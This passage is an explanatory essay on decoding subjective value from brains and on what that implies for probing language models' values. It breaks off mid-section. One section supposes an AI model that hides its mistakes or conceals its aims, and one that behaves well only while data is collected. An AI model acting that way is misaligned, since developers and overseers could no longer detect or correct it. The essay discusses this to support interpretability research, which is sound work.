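# What decoding value signals from brains suggests about reading values from neural networks

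## What does it mean to read values from a brain or a network?

Value decoding uses recorded activity to estimate how much a person, an animal or an artificial system wants something. It developed in neuroeconomics, which combines economics, psychology and neuroscience to study choice. Economists had supposed since the eighteenth century that people choose by working out what each option is worth to them and taking the best one, but nobody had observed this calculation in a brain. In 2006, as WashU Medicine recounts, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad described neurons that encode the subjective value of goods. They found these neurons in monkeys, in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. Researchers have since decoded value from human brain scans too, mostly from the OFC and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle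 part of the frontal lobe. More recently, they have applied the same methods to large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

In research on decoding value from brains, "value" means subjective value, a number for how much a chooser wants an option. Researchers infer it from choices or ratings, and it has no moral content. People who worry about an AI system's values use the word more broadly, to mean what the system pursues across all the situations it meets. The two senses are connected, since a system that would rather hide a mistake than admit it places a higher subjective value on hiding it.

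### From choices to numbers

Nobody can observe a subjective value directly. An observer sees choices, and what a chooser prefers, as shown by what it picks and not by what it says, is its revealed preference. The simplest rule appears in *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*: if a person takes A over B, infer that A has the higher value. That gives an order but no distances, and it stalls when the same person takes A on Monday and B on Tuesday. The standard remedy treats the wobble as information. If A beats B nearly every time, the two are far apart; if A wins slightly more than half the time, they are close. Give every option *i* a score *u*, and let

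P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one unit gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%.

Suppose a chooser takes A over B in 73% of trials and B over C in 73%. Inverting the formula gives the gap between two options' scores as ln(P / (1 − P)), and ln(0.73 / 0.27) is about 1, so we can score C at 0, B at 1 and A at 2. These scores predict that the chooser would take A over C in about 88% of trials, even though that pair has not been tested.

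That prediction can fail. If the chooser takes A over C in only 60% of trials, no set of scores reproduces all three results. With equal numbers of trials for each pair, maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the observed choices most probable, gives gaps of about 0.46 between A and B and between B and C. Those gaps imply choice rates of 61%, 61% and 72%, none of which matches the observed rate. A differently shaped curve would not help, because under any rule that makes choices more reliable as the gap widens, A must beat C at least as often as it beats B. If the mismatch is too large to be sampling noise, no single scale fits this chooser.

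The scores also have no meaningful zero point. Adding 100 to all of them leaves every prediction the same, so the fit can show that a chooser wants A more than B, but not that it wants either.

Researchers fit this kind of curve to monkeys, people and language models. *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications* (Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty, 2025) uses recordings from two macaques that chose between pictures worth one to five drops of juice. The monkeys almost always took the more valuable picture when the difference was two drops or more, but their choices varied from trial to trial when the values were equal or nearly so. *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, a web page from Wolfram Schultz's laboratory, describes a version for bundles of two rewards. Bundles that a monkey picks equally often get the same utility, and a transitivity check (if A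 beats B and B beats C, A should beat C) tests whether the scale is consistent. *Under construction* notes that laboratories usually measure value in people by dollars bid or by ratings. Ratings are easier to collect, but they record what people say they value.

For language models the procedure is nearly the same as for monkeys, with tasks in place of juice. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) showed a model two tasks at a time and had it choose which one to complete, shuffling the order so that a bias toward one position would not be mistaken for a preference. They used the choices to fit a score for each of 6,000 tasks, which ranged from ordinary chat requests to maths problems and harmful instructions. The scoring model is Thurstonian, meaning it uses the normal curve where the formula above uses the logistic one. This changes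 the 88% in the worked example to about 89%.

A single scale of value can describe choices well without existing inside the chooser. *Representations of Value in the Brain* presents the single scale as an axiom of economic models, mathematically required for choices to be internally consistent. The common-currency hypothesis goes further and claims that the brain itself puts unlike goods on one scale to compare them. Much imaging work favours this hypothesis, but *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* disputes it.

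### Recording and decoding

In single-cell recording, an electrode beside a neuron detects its spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons use to signal. Rouse and colleagues recorded an average of about 28 neurons per session and counted each neuron's spikes in twelve 50-millisecond windows around the moment when the monkey saw the second picture, which gives about 330 numbers per trial. The method measures timing precisely, but it samples only a tiny fraction of the region's neurons. It also requires surgery, which is why most of this work uses animals.

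Functional MRI covers the whole brain of a healthy volunteer, but it measures blood oxygen rather than neural firing. Active tissue draws in fresh blood after a delay of a few seconds, and the scanner detects the change. Vilarroya (2013), in *The challenges of neural mind-reading paradigms*, lists the belief that this signal marks neural activity among the assumptions the field has yet to justify. The scanner also divides the brain into blocks called voxels. The signal is coarse because a typical voxel of 27 cubic millimetres averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, according to Keller and Eisenmann (2026) in *Understanding Large Language Models*.

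Either kind of recording can feed a decoder, a statistical model that predicts a quantity such as value from neural activity. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes the usual method. Each cell or voxel is one axis of a space, so each trial is a point. Researchers use some of the trials to find the weights that best separate the points by condition or, for value, best turn each point into the right number. They then score the decoder on the remaining trials, rotate which trials are held out, and compare the average score with chance. Holding out trials matters a great deal because a session in Rouse and colleagues' data had only about 630 trials for those 330 inputs, and with so few trials per input a decoder can fit noise and still score well on the trials used to fit it.

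Most decoders are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of their inputs. A linear probe is a linear decoder for an artificial network, and Keller and Eisenmann regard it as essentially the same method as the pattern analysis of brain scans. Gilg and colleagues use the formula û = w·x + b, where x is the list of activations (the numbers passing through the network) at one layer at the end of the user's message, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and û is the predicted score of the task. The main difference from brain decoding is that an experimenter can read every activation in a network exactly and run the same input again as often as she likes.

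Whether a decoder needs to weight many inputs depends on whether the representation of value is localised in a few dedicated units or distributed over many units that also do other things. For example, one imaginary cell might fire at a rate of *value + alertness* and another at *alertness − value*. An observer couldn't infer the value from either cell alone, because a change in firing could come from a change in value or in alertness. Subtracting the second rate from the first and halving the result gives the value exactly. Averaging the two rates, as a voxel does, leaves only alertness.

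Studies have reported both distributed and localised value signals. *A Neural Population Code for Value in Human Orbitofrontal Cortex*, a 2026 preprint, notes that some OFC and vmPFC neurons become more active as subjective value rises while others become less active, but still decodes value from scans of those areas. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a sparse set of neurons carries reward information in language models. This may be the exception, since Keller and Eisenmann point out that artificial neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts.

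### Four claims that look like one

A newspaper report that scientists have read someone's preferences from a brain scan could mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that a value is *decodable*, meaning that a decoder recovers it from unseen activity better than chance. This is a claim about correlation. *Canonical template tracking* takes the common view that above-chance decoding reveals the content of the brain's representations. Ritchie and colleagues call this view the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false, because a decoder will use whatever separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Their best evidence comes from vision, where anatomists know roughly what the right answer is. Area V5 specialises in motion, yet one imaging study that they cite decoded motion with 86% accuracy from the primary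 visual cortex and only 65% from V5. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* shows that any systematic mapping between two codes is enough for decoding, using a simulation in which a decoder recovers the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features.

Failure to decode a signal is also weak evidence that the signal is absent. Single cells in a monkey's anterior face patches strongly encode a face's identity, but a decoder working from scans of the same patches could not recover it. If a probe finds no sign of a bad value in a network, the value may still be there.

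Calling a value *represented* claims more than that it can be decoded. By Ritchie and colleagues' definition, which they intend to be undemanding, some internal state must carry the information, and the system must do something with that state because of the information it carries. Some researchers dispute that value meets even this definition, most directly Hayden and Niv (2021) in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. One way to look for evidence that the brain uses information is to compare correct and incorrect trials. In a shape-discrimination experiment that Ritchie and colleagues describe, information about the shapes could be decoded from two visual regions, but only in the lateral occipital cortex was it present on correct trials and absent on incorrect ones. They do not think that such a link to behaviour is enough to show use, because a region may carry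 information that is merely correlated with what the brain uses.

A further claim is that the signal *drives choice*. A system could represent value but use it for something else. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, by Miller, Botvinick and Brody, describes one such case. Correlation cannot establish that a signal drives choice. Researchers have to intervene, by silencing or stimulating the cells or by adding a chosen direction to an artificial network's activations (called steering), and see whether the choices change.

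The last claim is that the decoder *works in new contexts*. Context here means the conditions of the choice, which include the other options, the goal, the state of the task or, for a language model, the prompt and the character it plays. A cross-context test checks this claim by fitting the decoder in one context and scoring it in another. Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, had people choose between a safe option and a lottery that they either saw or heard. A decoder trained on the visual trials could read value on the auditory trials, and vice versa. This shows that the decoder can work across senses, but not whether it works when the goal changes. Enel, Perkins and Rich (2021), in *Heterogeneous value coding in orbitofrontal populations*, review plenty of evidence that value coding in the OFC depends on context.

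Some of these four claims can hold without the others. A decoder might generalize across contexts because it reads a signal that reliably accompanies value but has no effect on behavior. A signal might drive choice in one setting and mean something different in another. Which claims matter depends on the use. Rouse and colleagues want a device that guesses which item its user wants, so decodability is enough, and they can use a complex non-linear decoder whether or not the monkey's brain does anything similar. Someone who wants to know what an AI system is pursuing, and whether it will still be pursuing it next week, needs evidence for nearly all four.

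### The argument under test

The case for optimism about reading values from networks can draw on research on brains. The version below is a reconstruction. Its parts are common in the literature, but the full argument is much less common.

1. Evolution did not design brains for anyone to read, and a brain computes value across many cells and areas.
2. Researchers can decode subjective value from brains anyway.
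3. So a system need not be legible by design, or keep its values in one place, for an outsider to decode them.
4. Trained neural networks are alike in this respect: nobody wrote their values in, and the relevant information is often spread over many units.
5. So values may be decodable from networks that do not store them explicitly.

Line 3 follows if line 2 is true, because one counterexample defeats a general rule. The argument then depends on which of the four claims "decode" stands for in line 2, and on whether the similarity in line 4 includes the features that made it possible to read values from brains. The "may" in line 5 is therefore a necessary qualification.

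The most closely related published work is *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes. He hopes for a "digital neuroscience" that would let people read an AI system's aims directly instead of inferring them from behaviour. But he does not treat the human brain as an encouraging precedent, and he thinks this hope would fail if digital brains stayed about as hard to learn from as human ones. The forum post *Neuroscience and Alignment* instead proposes that researchers decode human values from brains and give them to machines. One commenter there doubts the premise that both pieces share, and expects that finding values by inspecting a model's linear representations from the bottom up will be far from trivial.

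Reading values from a system is useful because small value errors, differences between what the system pursues and what its makers meant it to pursue, barely show in behaviour. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to rank admitting a mistake above hiding it by 5 units on the scale above, but training produces a gap of 4. By the formula, the intended assistant would hide 0.7% of its mistakes and the actual one 1.8%. In fifty tests, either would most likely hide a mistake once or never, but over a million mistakes the actual assistant would hide about 11,000 more. Developers won't correct an error they haven't noticed. Karnofsky adds a worse case, in which a system hides its aims well enough to look the same as one with nothing to hide. A reading of a system's values would serve as an early warning even if it came with no means of repair.

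A probe like Gilg and colleagues' learns from scores based on a system's choices. If the system behaves well whenever anyone is collecting data, the scores will reflect that good behavior, and so will the probe's predictions on any similar test. The probe can reveal an error that the choices did not show only if it stays accurate for options and contexts outside its training data.

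## Where does value appear in the brain, and how can so spread-out a signal be read?

The founding evidence for value signals in single cells comes from monkeys choosing between juices. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, offered monkeys two juices in varying amounts and recorded 931 cells in the OFC while the animals chose. When offered one drop of each, a monkey takes the juice it prefers, juice A. As the experimenters add drops of juice B, the monkey starts to choose B some of the time, and eventually almost every time. The indifference point is the offer at which it takes each juice half the time. In one session this was 4.1 drops of B to one drop of A, so a drop of A was worth 4.1 drops of B to that monkey. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, explicitly assume that value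 rises in proportion to quantity. Under that assumption, every offer in the session has a value on one scale. The table gives the values of six possible offers in drops of B.

| Offer | Usual choice | Offer value of A | Offer value of B | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 A or 1 B | A | 12.3 | 1 | 12.3 |
| 2 A or 1 B | A | 8.2 | 1 | 8.2 |
| 1 A or 1 B | A | 4.1 | 1 | 4.1 |
| 1 A or 3 B | A | 4.1 | 3 | 4.1 |
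| 1 A or 6 B | B | 4.1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 A or 10 B | B | 4.1 | 10 | 10 |

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe three types of cell in these recordings. Offer value cells follow the value of one juice, whether or not the monkey takes it. Chosen value cells follow the value of whatever the monkey takes. Taste cells, which later papers call chosen juice cells, fire at one rate when the monkey takes juice A and at another when it takes juice B, regardless of the amount.

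The chosen value column shows how a cell that follows value differs from one that follows quantity. A cell that counted drops in the chosen option would fire more for ten drops of B than for three drops of A. A chosen value cell would fire more for the three drops of A, because they are worth more to this monkey. Researchers can also use these cells to estimate the exchange rate between A and B. If a cell's firing rises three times as steeply per drop of A as per drop of B, they can estimate that one drop of A is worth three drops of B. In slides for a talk, Padoa-Schioppa (2010) shows an example in which the relative value was 3.2 when estimated from the monkey's choices and 3.0 when estimated from the neurons.

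Two other results supported the finding. The cells kept their response when the juices swapped sides on the screen, and when the monkey had to move its eyes left instead of right to get the juice it wanted, so the signal depended on the juice rather than on a place or a movement. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also report that the three variables explained the population's activity significantly better than many others the experimenters tested. One of those others was the difference between the two offer values, which is surprising at first, since the choice depends on that difference.

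The responses of OFC cells can change while the juice stays the same, which suggests that the cells don't just respond to something physical in it. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) had monkeys choose between bundles of two rewards. Drinking reduced the appeal of one reward more than the other, and both the monkeys' choices and the responses of OFC cells shifted accordingly. *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2019) reported OFC signals that combined the two juices in a bundle into a single number. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review work from other laboratories showing that OFC responses also depend on delay, the probability of getting the juice and the effort required. In one of these experiments, male monkeys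 gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and the cells' responses followed the value that this trade implied.

### From juice to a common currency

All of these rewards were given to thirsty animals in a laboratory. The common-currency hypothesis is about goods that have nothing obvious in common, which are easier to test with people. In 2009 Chib, Rangel and colleagues, in *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods*, scanned people while they made real purchases of food, other consumer goods and gambles for money. In each category, activity in the vmPFC rose with the value a person placed on the goods, and a single area within the vmPFC showed this pattern for all three. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a review, adds that participants found all the categories rewarding and gave them similar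 values.

The hypothesis predicts this result, but the result is weaker evidence than it looks. A currency lets different goods be compared on one scale, so on the strict version of the hypothesis, a snack and a mug should produce the same signal if a person would pay three dollars for each. But an area where activity rises with the value of both snacks and mugs might have a different scale for each. It might even contain separate snack cells and mug cells, too close together for a scanner to distinguish.

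*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* argues against a common currency, but it describes a study in which people traded money against the chance to look at attractive faces, and activity in the back part of the vmPFC and OFC tracked each person's exchange rate between the two. Decoding can also test whether the pattern of activity is the same for different goods, not only whether its overall level rises. In *Category-dependent and category-independent goal-value codes in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, McNamee, Rangel and O'Doherty (2013) report that some value codes in the vmPFC depend on the type of good and some do not. Researchers looking for a common scale and researchers looking for separate scales could therefore both find what they expected in the same region. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* counts the evidence for a common scale as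 broad and convergent, but it draws on behaviour and computational models as well as scans.

### Two hundred scanning studies

A single imaging study is a poor guide to where in the brain something happens. Studies in this field typically have fewer than twenty participants, and researchers often look hardest at the regions where they expect an effect. Meta-analyses pool the locations that many studies report. In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) used a meta-analysis to conclude that a common scale of value shows up mainly in one part of the vmPFC and OFC. Their analysis covered only the vmPFC and its neighbours, so it could show that results for different rewards overlap there but could not rule out a common scale elsewhere in the brain.

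Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, combined 206 published fMRI studies, with 3,857 participants, to search the whole brain for value signals. They left out results from analyses restricted to a region chosen in advance. They also required independent evidence, such as choices or ratings, that one outcome was worth more to the participants than another, which excluded studies that had inferred value from brain activity. For each study they marked every point in the brain within 10 millimetres of a reported peak, then calculated the percentage of studies in which each point was marked. To find out what chance would produce, they scattered the peaks at random 5,000 times, keeping each in tissue of a similar type because even spurious peaks are more common in grey matter.

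The highest score for activity that rises with value was 42%, in the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that is important for learning from reward. The vmPFC reached 23.5%. These scores measure how often studies report activity at a location, not how strong the signal is. By a looser criterion, a peak anywhere in the vmPFC, 112 of the 200 studies that reported such activity qualified (56%). Only 12 of the 77 studies that found activity rising as value *fell* had a peak there. So the vmPFC is the best-supported area of the cortex for a signal that simply goes up with value, but 44% of the studies that found a rising signal did not report one there.

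In other areas, the studies disagreed about whether activity rises or falls with value. The anterior insula, a patch of cortex folded deep in the side of the brain, and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, higher up on the inner wall of the frontal lobe, showed reliable clusters of both effects. Bartra and colleagues suggest a U-shaped response, greatest for very good and very bad outcomes and smallest for indifferent ones. An experiment with only prizes covers the right half of the U, where activity rises with value, and one with only losses covers the left half, where activity rises as outcomes get worse. Such a response fits arousal or salience (how much something grabs attention) better than value, but an experimenter who never includes a loss cannot tell the two apart.

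In the striatum, the front, lower part mostly shows activity that rises with value, while the parts above and behind it show a mixture. Bartra and colleagues found the rising signal in both the vmPFC and the front of the striatum, when people were deciding and when they received the outcome, and for both money and basic rewards such as food and drink. They conclude that these two regions form the core of a valuation system. But the 10-millimetre radius encloses about four cubic centimetres of tissue, so overlap between money studies and juice studies cannot show that the same cells respond to both.

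The studies in that analysis measured value in many different ways, so it is hard to know whether they all measured the same thing. *Economic value in the brain* (Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) covers only studies that used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak auction, 24 of them with 731 participants. In this auction a person bids for an item, and a random draw sets the price. If the price is at or below the bid, the person buys the item at that price, and otherwise there is no sale. Suppose a snack is worth three dollars to you. If you bid four and the price is 3.50, you overpay by fifty cents. If you bid two and the price is 2.50, you miss a bargain worth fifty cents. Your best bid is therefore three dollars, what the snack is worth to you. The auction thus gives a number for each item, while choices between items give only a ranking.

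Activity increased with the bids in the left vmPFC and in the ventral striatum on both sides, as in the larger analysis. It also increased in two areas on the outer side of the right frontal lobe and in the right anterior insula. The insula result fits a U-shaped response as well as it fits a value signal, because nobody in a standard auction bids below zero, so the experiment covers only the right half of the U.

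Value signals also appear in different places in human scans and monkey recordings. In people the strongest evidence is in the vmPFC, along the inner wall of the frontal lobe, while in monkeys the value cells are in the central OFC, further to the side. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai call the discrepancy puzzling because the two regions have largely separate connections. They consider several explanations, including differences between the species, the monkeys' months of training, and the often weak or distorted scanner signals from the central OFC, which could make scans miss value signals there. *Bridging across functional models* (Pessiglione and Daunizeau, 2021) cites two studies that support this last explanation, in which electrodes in patients with epilepsy recorded similar value signals in the middle and at the side of the OFC.

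### Value signals outside the frontal lobe

Researchers disagree about the frontal lobe, but a decoder could also succeed elsewhere in the brain. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites studies that found cells representing the values of offered and chosen goods in many brain regions. Shuster and Levy, whose value decoder transferred between sight and hearing, also found that the visual cortex is sensitive to value only in what people see, and the auditory cortex only in what they hear.

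Reward signals are even more widespread. Vickery, Chun and Lee (2011), in *Ubiquity and specificity of reinforcement signals throughout the human brain*, scanned people playing matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors against a computer. The players' choices could be decoded from only a limited set of regions, but their wins and losses could be decoded from nearly every part of the cortex and the structures beneath it. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of neuroscience groups, recorded 621,733 individual neurons across 279 brain areas in 139 mice. The mice turned a wheel to report where an image had appeared and earned water for correct answers. Responses to the reward were widespread.

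Winning a round or tasting water is different from evaluating an option, though. The outcome of a choice can affect activity across the whole brain even if only part of the brain was involved in choosing. A mouse that has just received water also licks, so some of the activity may reflect movement. These studies show how widely reward signals spread, which is a good reason to distrust any argument that a region has a special role in valuation because decoding succeeds there.

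The form of the signal also varies between species. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, gave mice a version of the juice task and found the same groups of cells as in monkeys, encoding the value of individual options, the value of the chosen option and the choice itself. But cells in mice track the value of the juice on one side, whereas cells in monkeys track the value of one type of juice wherever it appears. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that in rats, one group of cells encodes how much food is coming and another how long the wait will be, so no single cell encodes the value of the whole option. They note that this may be due as much to the tasks rats do as to their brains.

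### Adding up weak signals

Within the OFC, the signal looks untidy. *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions* (Xie and Padoa-Schioppa, 2016) reports that 504 of 718 recorded cells responded to the task, while the other 30% did not. Value cells also differ in direction. Pessiglione and Daunizeau report that in one set of monkey recordings, 53.8% of the cells fired more as value rose and the rest fired less. OFC cells also rescale their firing to the range of values on offer, so a given firing rate does not correspond to a fixed value.

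An observer can still read such a population accurately, and a short calculation shows why. A cell's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the gap between its average firing on high-value trials and on low-value trials, divided by the standard deviation of its firing from one trial to the next. Suppose an observer has to guess from one cell's firing on a single trial whether the value was high or low, and each is equally likely. If the noise follows a normal curve, the best rule is to draw a line halfway between the two averages. This rule is right with probability

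accuracy = Φ(d′ / 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x standard deviations. A cell with d′ = 0.2 gives Φ(0.1), or about 54%, which is barely better than a coin.

Now suppose the observer adds up the responses of 100 cells like this, each with independent noise, weighting cells that fire more for high value by +1 and cells that fire less by −1. The gaps add up to 100 × 0.2 = 20, measured in standard deviations of a single cell. The noise partly cancels, because some cells fire too much on a given trial while others fire too little, so its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of cells, to 10. The total therefore has d′ = 20 / 10 = 2, and the observer is right Φ(1), or about 84%, of the time.

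The observer's accuracy depends heavily on the minus signs. If 54 of the cells are positive and 46 are negative, close to the split in the monkey data, and the observer adds up their firing without the minus signs, most of the signal cancels. The gap is (54 − 46) × 0.2 = 1.6, d′ falls to 0.16 and accuracy falls to 53%, which is worse than using one cell. A voxel has this problem because the blood signal roughly follows the total activity of its cells. But a voxel has hundreds of thousands of cells, so a slight surplus of positive ones can still move the total, although Pessiglione and Daunizeau found correlations of only 0.05 to 0.1 in their own human data.

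The observer also has to learn which cells need a minus sign, using trials on which the value is already known. Noisy cells require many such trials. With 50 high-value and 50 low-value trials, the observer would get the sign right for about 84% of the cells in this example, and accuracy on new trials would be about 75%. With 200 trials of each kind, the signs would be right for about 98% of the cells and accuracy would reach 83%. Reading a signal spread over many weak cells therefore takes more labelled data than reading one in a few strong cells, even if both carry the same information.

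Independent noise is a generous assumption, since neighbouring cells share inputs and tend to fluctuate together. The worst case is noise that imitates a change in value by raising the positive cells and lowering the negative ones at the same moment. If every pair of cells shares noise of this kind with a correlation of ρ, then

pooled d′ = d′ √N / √(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

for N cells. With ρ = 0.1, the 100 cells reach a d′ of only 0.61, and the observer is right 62% of the time instead of 84%. Adding more cells hardly helps, because the formula levels off at d′ / √ρ, which here is 0.63. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces the accuracy of 100 cells to 76%, and caps the accuracy of any number of cells at 84%. When a decoder stops improving as researchers record more cells, the reason may be shared noise of this kind, and a better decoder would not fix it.

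Shared noise does much less harm when it raises every cell's activity alike, as a burst of alertness might. With 50 positive cells, 50 negative cells and the same correlation of 0.1, subtracting the negative cells' activity from the positive cells' removes the shared noise and gives 85% accuracy, slightly better than with independent noise. A plain average of all the cells would cancel the value signal, because positive and negative cells respond to value in opposite directions.

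### What the weights leave open

A weighted sum can recover value from cells like these, but its weights are a poor guide to which cells hold the value. If the imaginary cell that fires at a rate of *value + alertness* is paired this time with one that fires at a rate of *alertness* alone, the best decoder subtracts the second rate from the first. The second cell then has as large a weight as the first, even though it contains no information about value. In real recordings, cells with no tuning to value can get large weights in the same way, by cancelling noise in other cells.

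The weights also need not be unique. If two cells carry identical signals, a decoder can use either one or any mixture of the two and make the same predictions. Nearly identical signals are common in the brain, and how a decoder weights them depends on chance variation in the data. Two laboratories could therefore fit equally accurate decoders to the same area and publish quite different lists of its most important cells. Such a list is little help in deciding which cells to silence or stimulate.

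Decoding is just as unreliable as a guide to where the brain works out value. Suppose a region represents a juice's sweetness and amount without combining them, and that, for this monkey, value happens to equal three times the sweetness plus twice the amount. A linear decoder trained on the region will settle on weights of 3 and 2 and predict value perfectly, but the decoder is computing that value itself, with weights it learned from the monkey's choices. A flexible non-linear decoder is even more capable of this, and might succeed in any region that represents the relevant facts about an option.

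Padoa-Schioppa spent years showing that values are present in the OFC, yet Jezzini and Padoa-Schioppa (2024) write in *Neuronal Activity in the Gustatory Cortex during Economic Choice* that nobody knows where the brain first computes the value of an offer. It might happen in the OFC or in an earlier area. For food and drink, they regard the taste area of the anterior insula as the main candidate for an earlier site.

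### Value as the output of a network

Pessiglione and Daunizeau think the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) constructs values, and they have built a model to show how. Their model outputs values, whereas most models of choice start with the options' values and explain how a chooser picks between them. Pessiglione and Daunizeau consider explaining the choice easy and explaining where the values come from hard.

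They first reject the idea that OFC cells encode value the way visual cells encode movement. Visual cells have preferred stimuli, such as movement to the left. If OFC cells likewise had preferred values, some would fire most for poor options and others for excellent ones. Every value would then excite about the same number of cells, so total activity would not rise with value, but scans show that it does. Their other objection is conceptual. The brain can detect movement because it exists in the world, but subjective value does not. If the OFC merely encoded a value it received, some other region must already have produced it.

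In their model the OFC has two layers. Cells in the input layer respond to the features of an option, such as its colour, its sugar content or how long the chooser must wait for it, and each cell in the integration layer combines their signals. A neuron outside the OFC can then read off the value as a weighted sum of the integration layer's activity, with some weights positive and others negative, so no individual OFC cell needs to represent value.

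They simulated many versions of this network with random connections, varying the proportion of integration cells and the proportion of positive weights. They kept only the versions whose total activity correlated with value about as weakly as in human recordings, between 0.05 and 0.1. In these versions, the share of cells with a positive relation to value ranged from 49.8% to 65.6%. The average was 52.2%, close to the 53.8% in the monkey recordings. This would explain why scans of people show activity rising with value while a monkey's cells seem almost evenly divided. But the agreement is modest evidence, because so many settings of the network are compatible with it. Pessiglione and Daunizeau say that the true proportion in the OFC is unknown, and that the low correlations in people could come from noise in the recordings instead.

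The model also bears on a long-running dispute over whether the OFC has a role in valuation. Other researchers have decoded from the OFC where a trial falls within the structure of a task, even after controlling for value, and some take this as evidence against such a role. In the model, the network must carry both kinds of information, because it computes value from the features that locate a trial within the task.

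A choice requires at least two values, so Pessiglione and Daunizeau added feedback connections that let the integration layer hold the previous option's value while it computes the current one's. The same cells carry both values, and the reader recovers each with a different set of weights. The only direct evidence they give for this arrangement in the brain is another scientist's unpublished analysis of monkey recordings. The arrangement does lead to a prediction about damage to the layer. When they removed some of its cells, the network began to value the same option differently depending on whether it came first or second, and to form circular preferences among three options (A over B, B over C, C over A). Once they had removed more than 70% of the cells, circular preferences were more common than random values would produce. When they removed all the cells, circular preferences disappeared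 because the network no longer distinguished between the options.

If the model is right, the OFC stores a lasting set of connections that turns features into values, rather than storing the value of an apple itself. The apple's value appears in the activity of the cells while the chooser considers an apple. The network can also produce values for new items, as long as their features are familiar. An observer recording its activity could estimate the value it assigns to an option by presenting that option and decoding the response, but would learn nothing directly about options that had not been presented.

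## How well do decoded value signals predict what someone will choose?

The obvious way to test a decoded value is to show a person two options, estimate the value of each from the brain's response, and see whether the person takes the one with the higher estimate. Guessing is right half the time, so a useful decoder has to score above 50%. The score depends on which data the researchers held out when they fitted the decoder. New trials with familiar goods are the easiest test, new goods are harder, and new people are harder still.

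If the recording covers the moment of choice, a decoder may score well by detecting the decision itself, or preparation to press a button, without reading any value. Several research groups have therefore scanned people who were only looking at goods, then tried to predict their later choices.

### Choices predicted from looking

Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues (2011), in *Choice from non-choice*, first scanned people while they decided whether to play lotteries, and used the scans to find the areas that responded to value in each person's brain. They then scanned the same people looking at pictures of DVDs, CDs, stationery and lotteries. After the scan, the participants chose between every possible pair of items, twice. Activity in the striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex while they looked at the pictures predicted these choices. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity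 Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, report an overall accuracy of 61%, which they describe as a modest improvement on the earlier study. They also point out that participants in the earlier study had to decide every few trials whether to buy one of the items, which may have kept them thinking about buying the rest of the time.

Tusche, Bode and Haynes (2010) tested whether brain activity predicts choices even when people aren't attending to the products. One group rated cars in the scanner, while the other did a distracting visual task with the cars in the background. In both groups, brain activity predicted which cars people later chose to "buy" nearly three-quarters of the time, according to Daily Research News. But the purchases were hypothetical, and Smith and colleagues note that neither of these earlier studies fitted a decoder on one set of goods and tested it on another.

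Smith and colleagues took choice out of the scanner altogether. Twenty-seven hungry people looked at pictures of 100 snacks, three times each, knowing that they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one of them at the end. Nobody told them that they would later choose between the snacks. Once out of the scanner they chose between pairs, and then rated every snack from −3 to 3. The decoder uses the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model, with brain activity in place of the scores:

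P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + w·(v_i − v_j))))

Here v_i is the list of one person's voxel responses to snack *i*, w is a list of weights and c is a constant. The grey matter in each scan filled about 45,000 voxels, but the decoder had only 48 choices per person to learn from, so a model using every voxel could fit those choices perfectly and still fail to predict new ones. The researchers fitted the weights with LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. It kept about 21 voxels on average.

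The researchers also made sure that chance accuracy was exactly 50%. People picked the snack on the left 53% of the time, so a decoder could have scored slightly above 50% by always predicting "left". To prevent this, the researchers labelled one snack in each pair the target, arranged the labels so that people chose the target in exactly half the pairs, and had the decoder predict whether the person took the target.

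### A mistake that gave 80%

The first version of the experiment produced a much better but incorrect result. The first ten participants chose between 200 pairs drawn at random from the 100 snacks, so most snacks in the test choices had also appeared in the training choices. Accuracy was well above 80%, which Smith and colleagues thought was too good to be true.

Of 45,000 voxels, one probably happened to respond only to pretzels, for example. The decoder can use that voxel to identify pretzels, and the weight it gives the voxel then reflects where pretzels come in the person's ranking. If the person chose pretzels over crisps and crisps over raisins in the training data, the decoder will correctly predict pretzels over raisins. It has learned the ranking from the choices and is using the brain activity only to tell which snack is on the screen.

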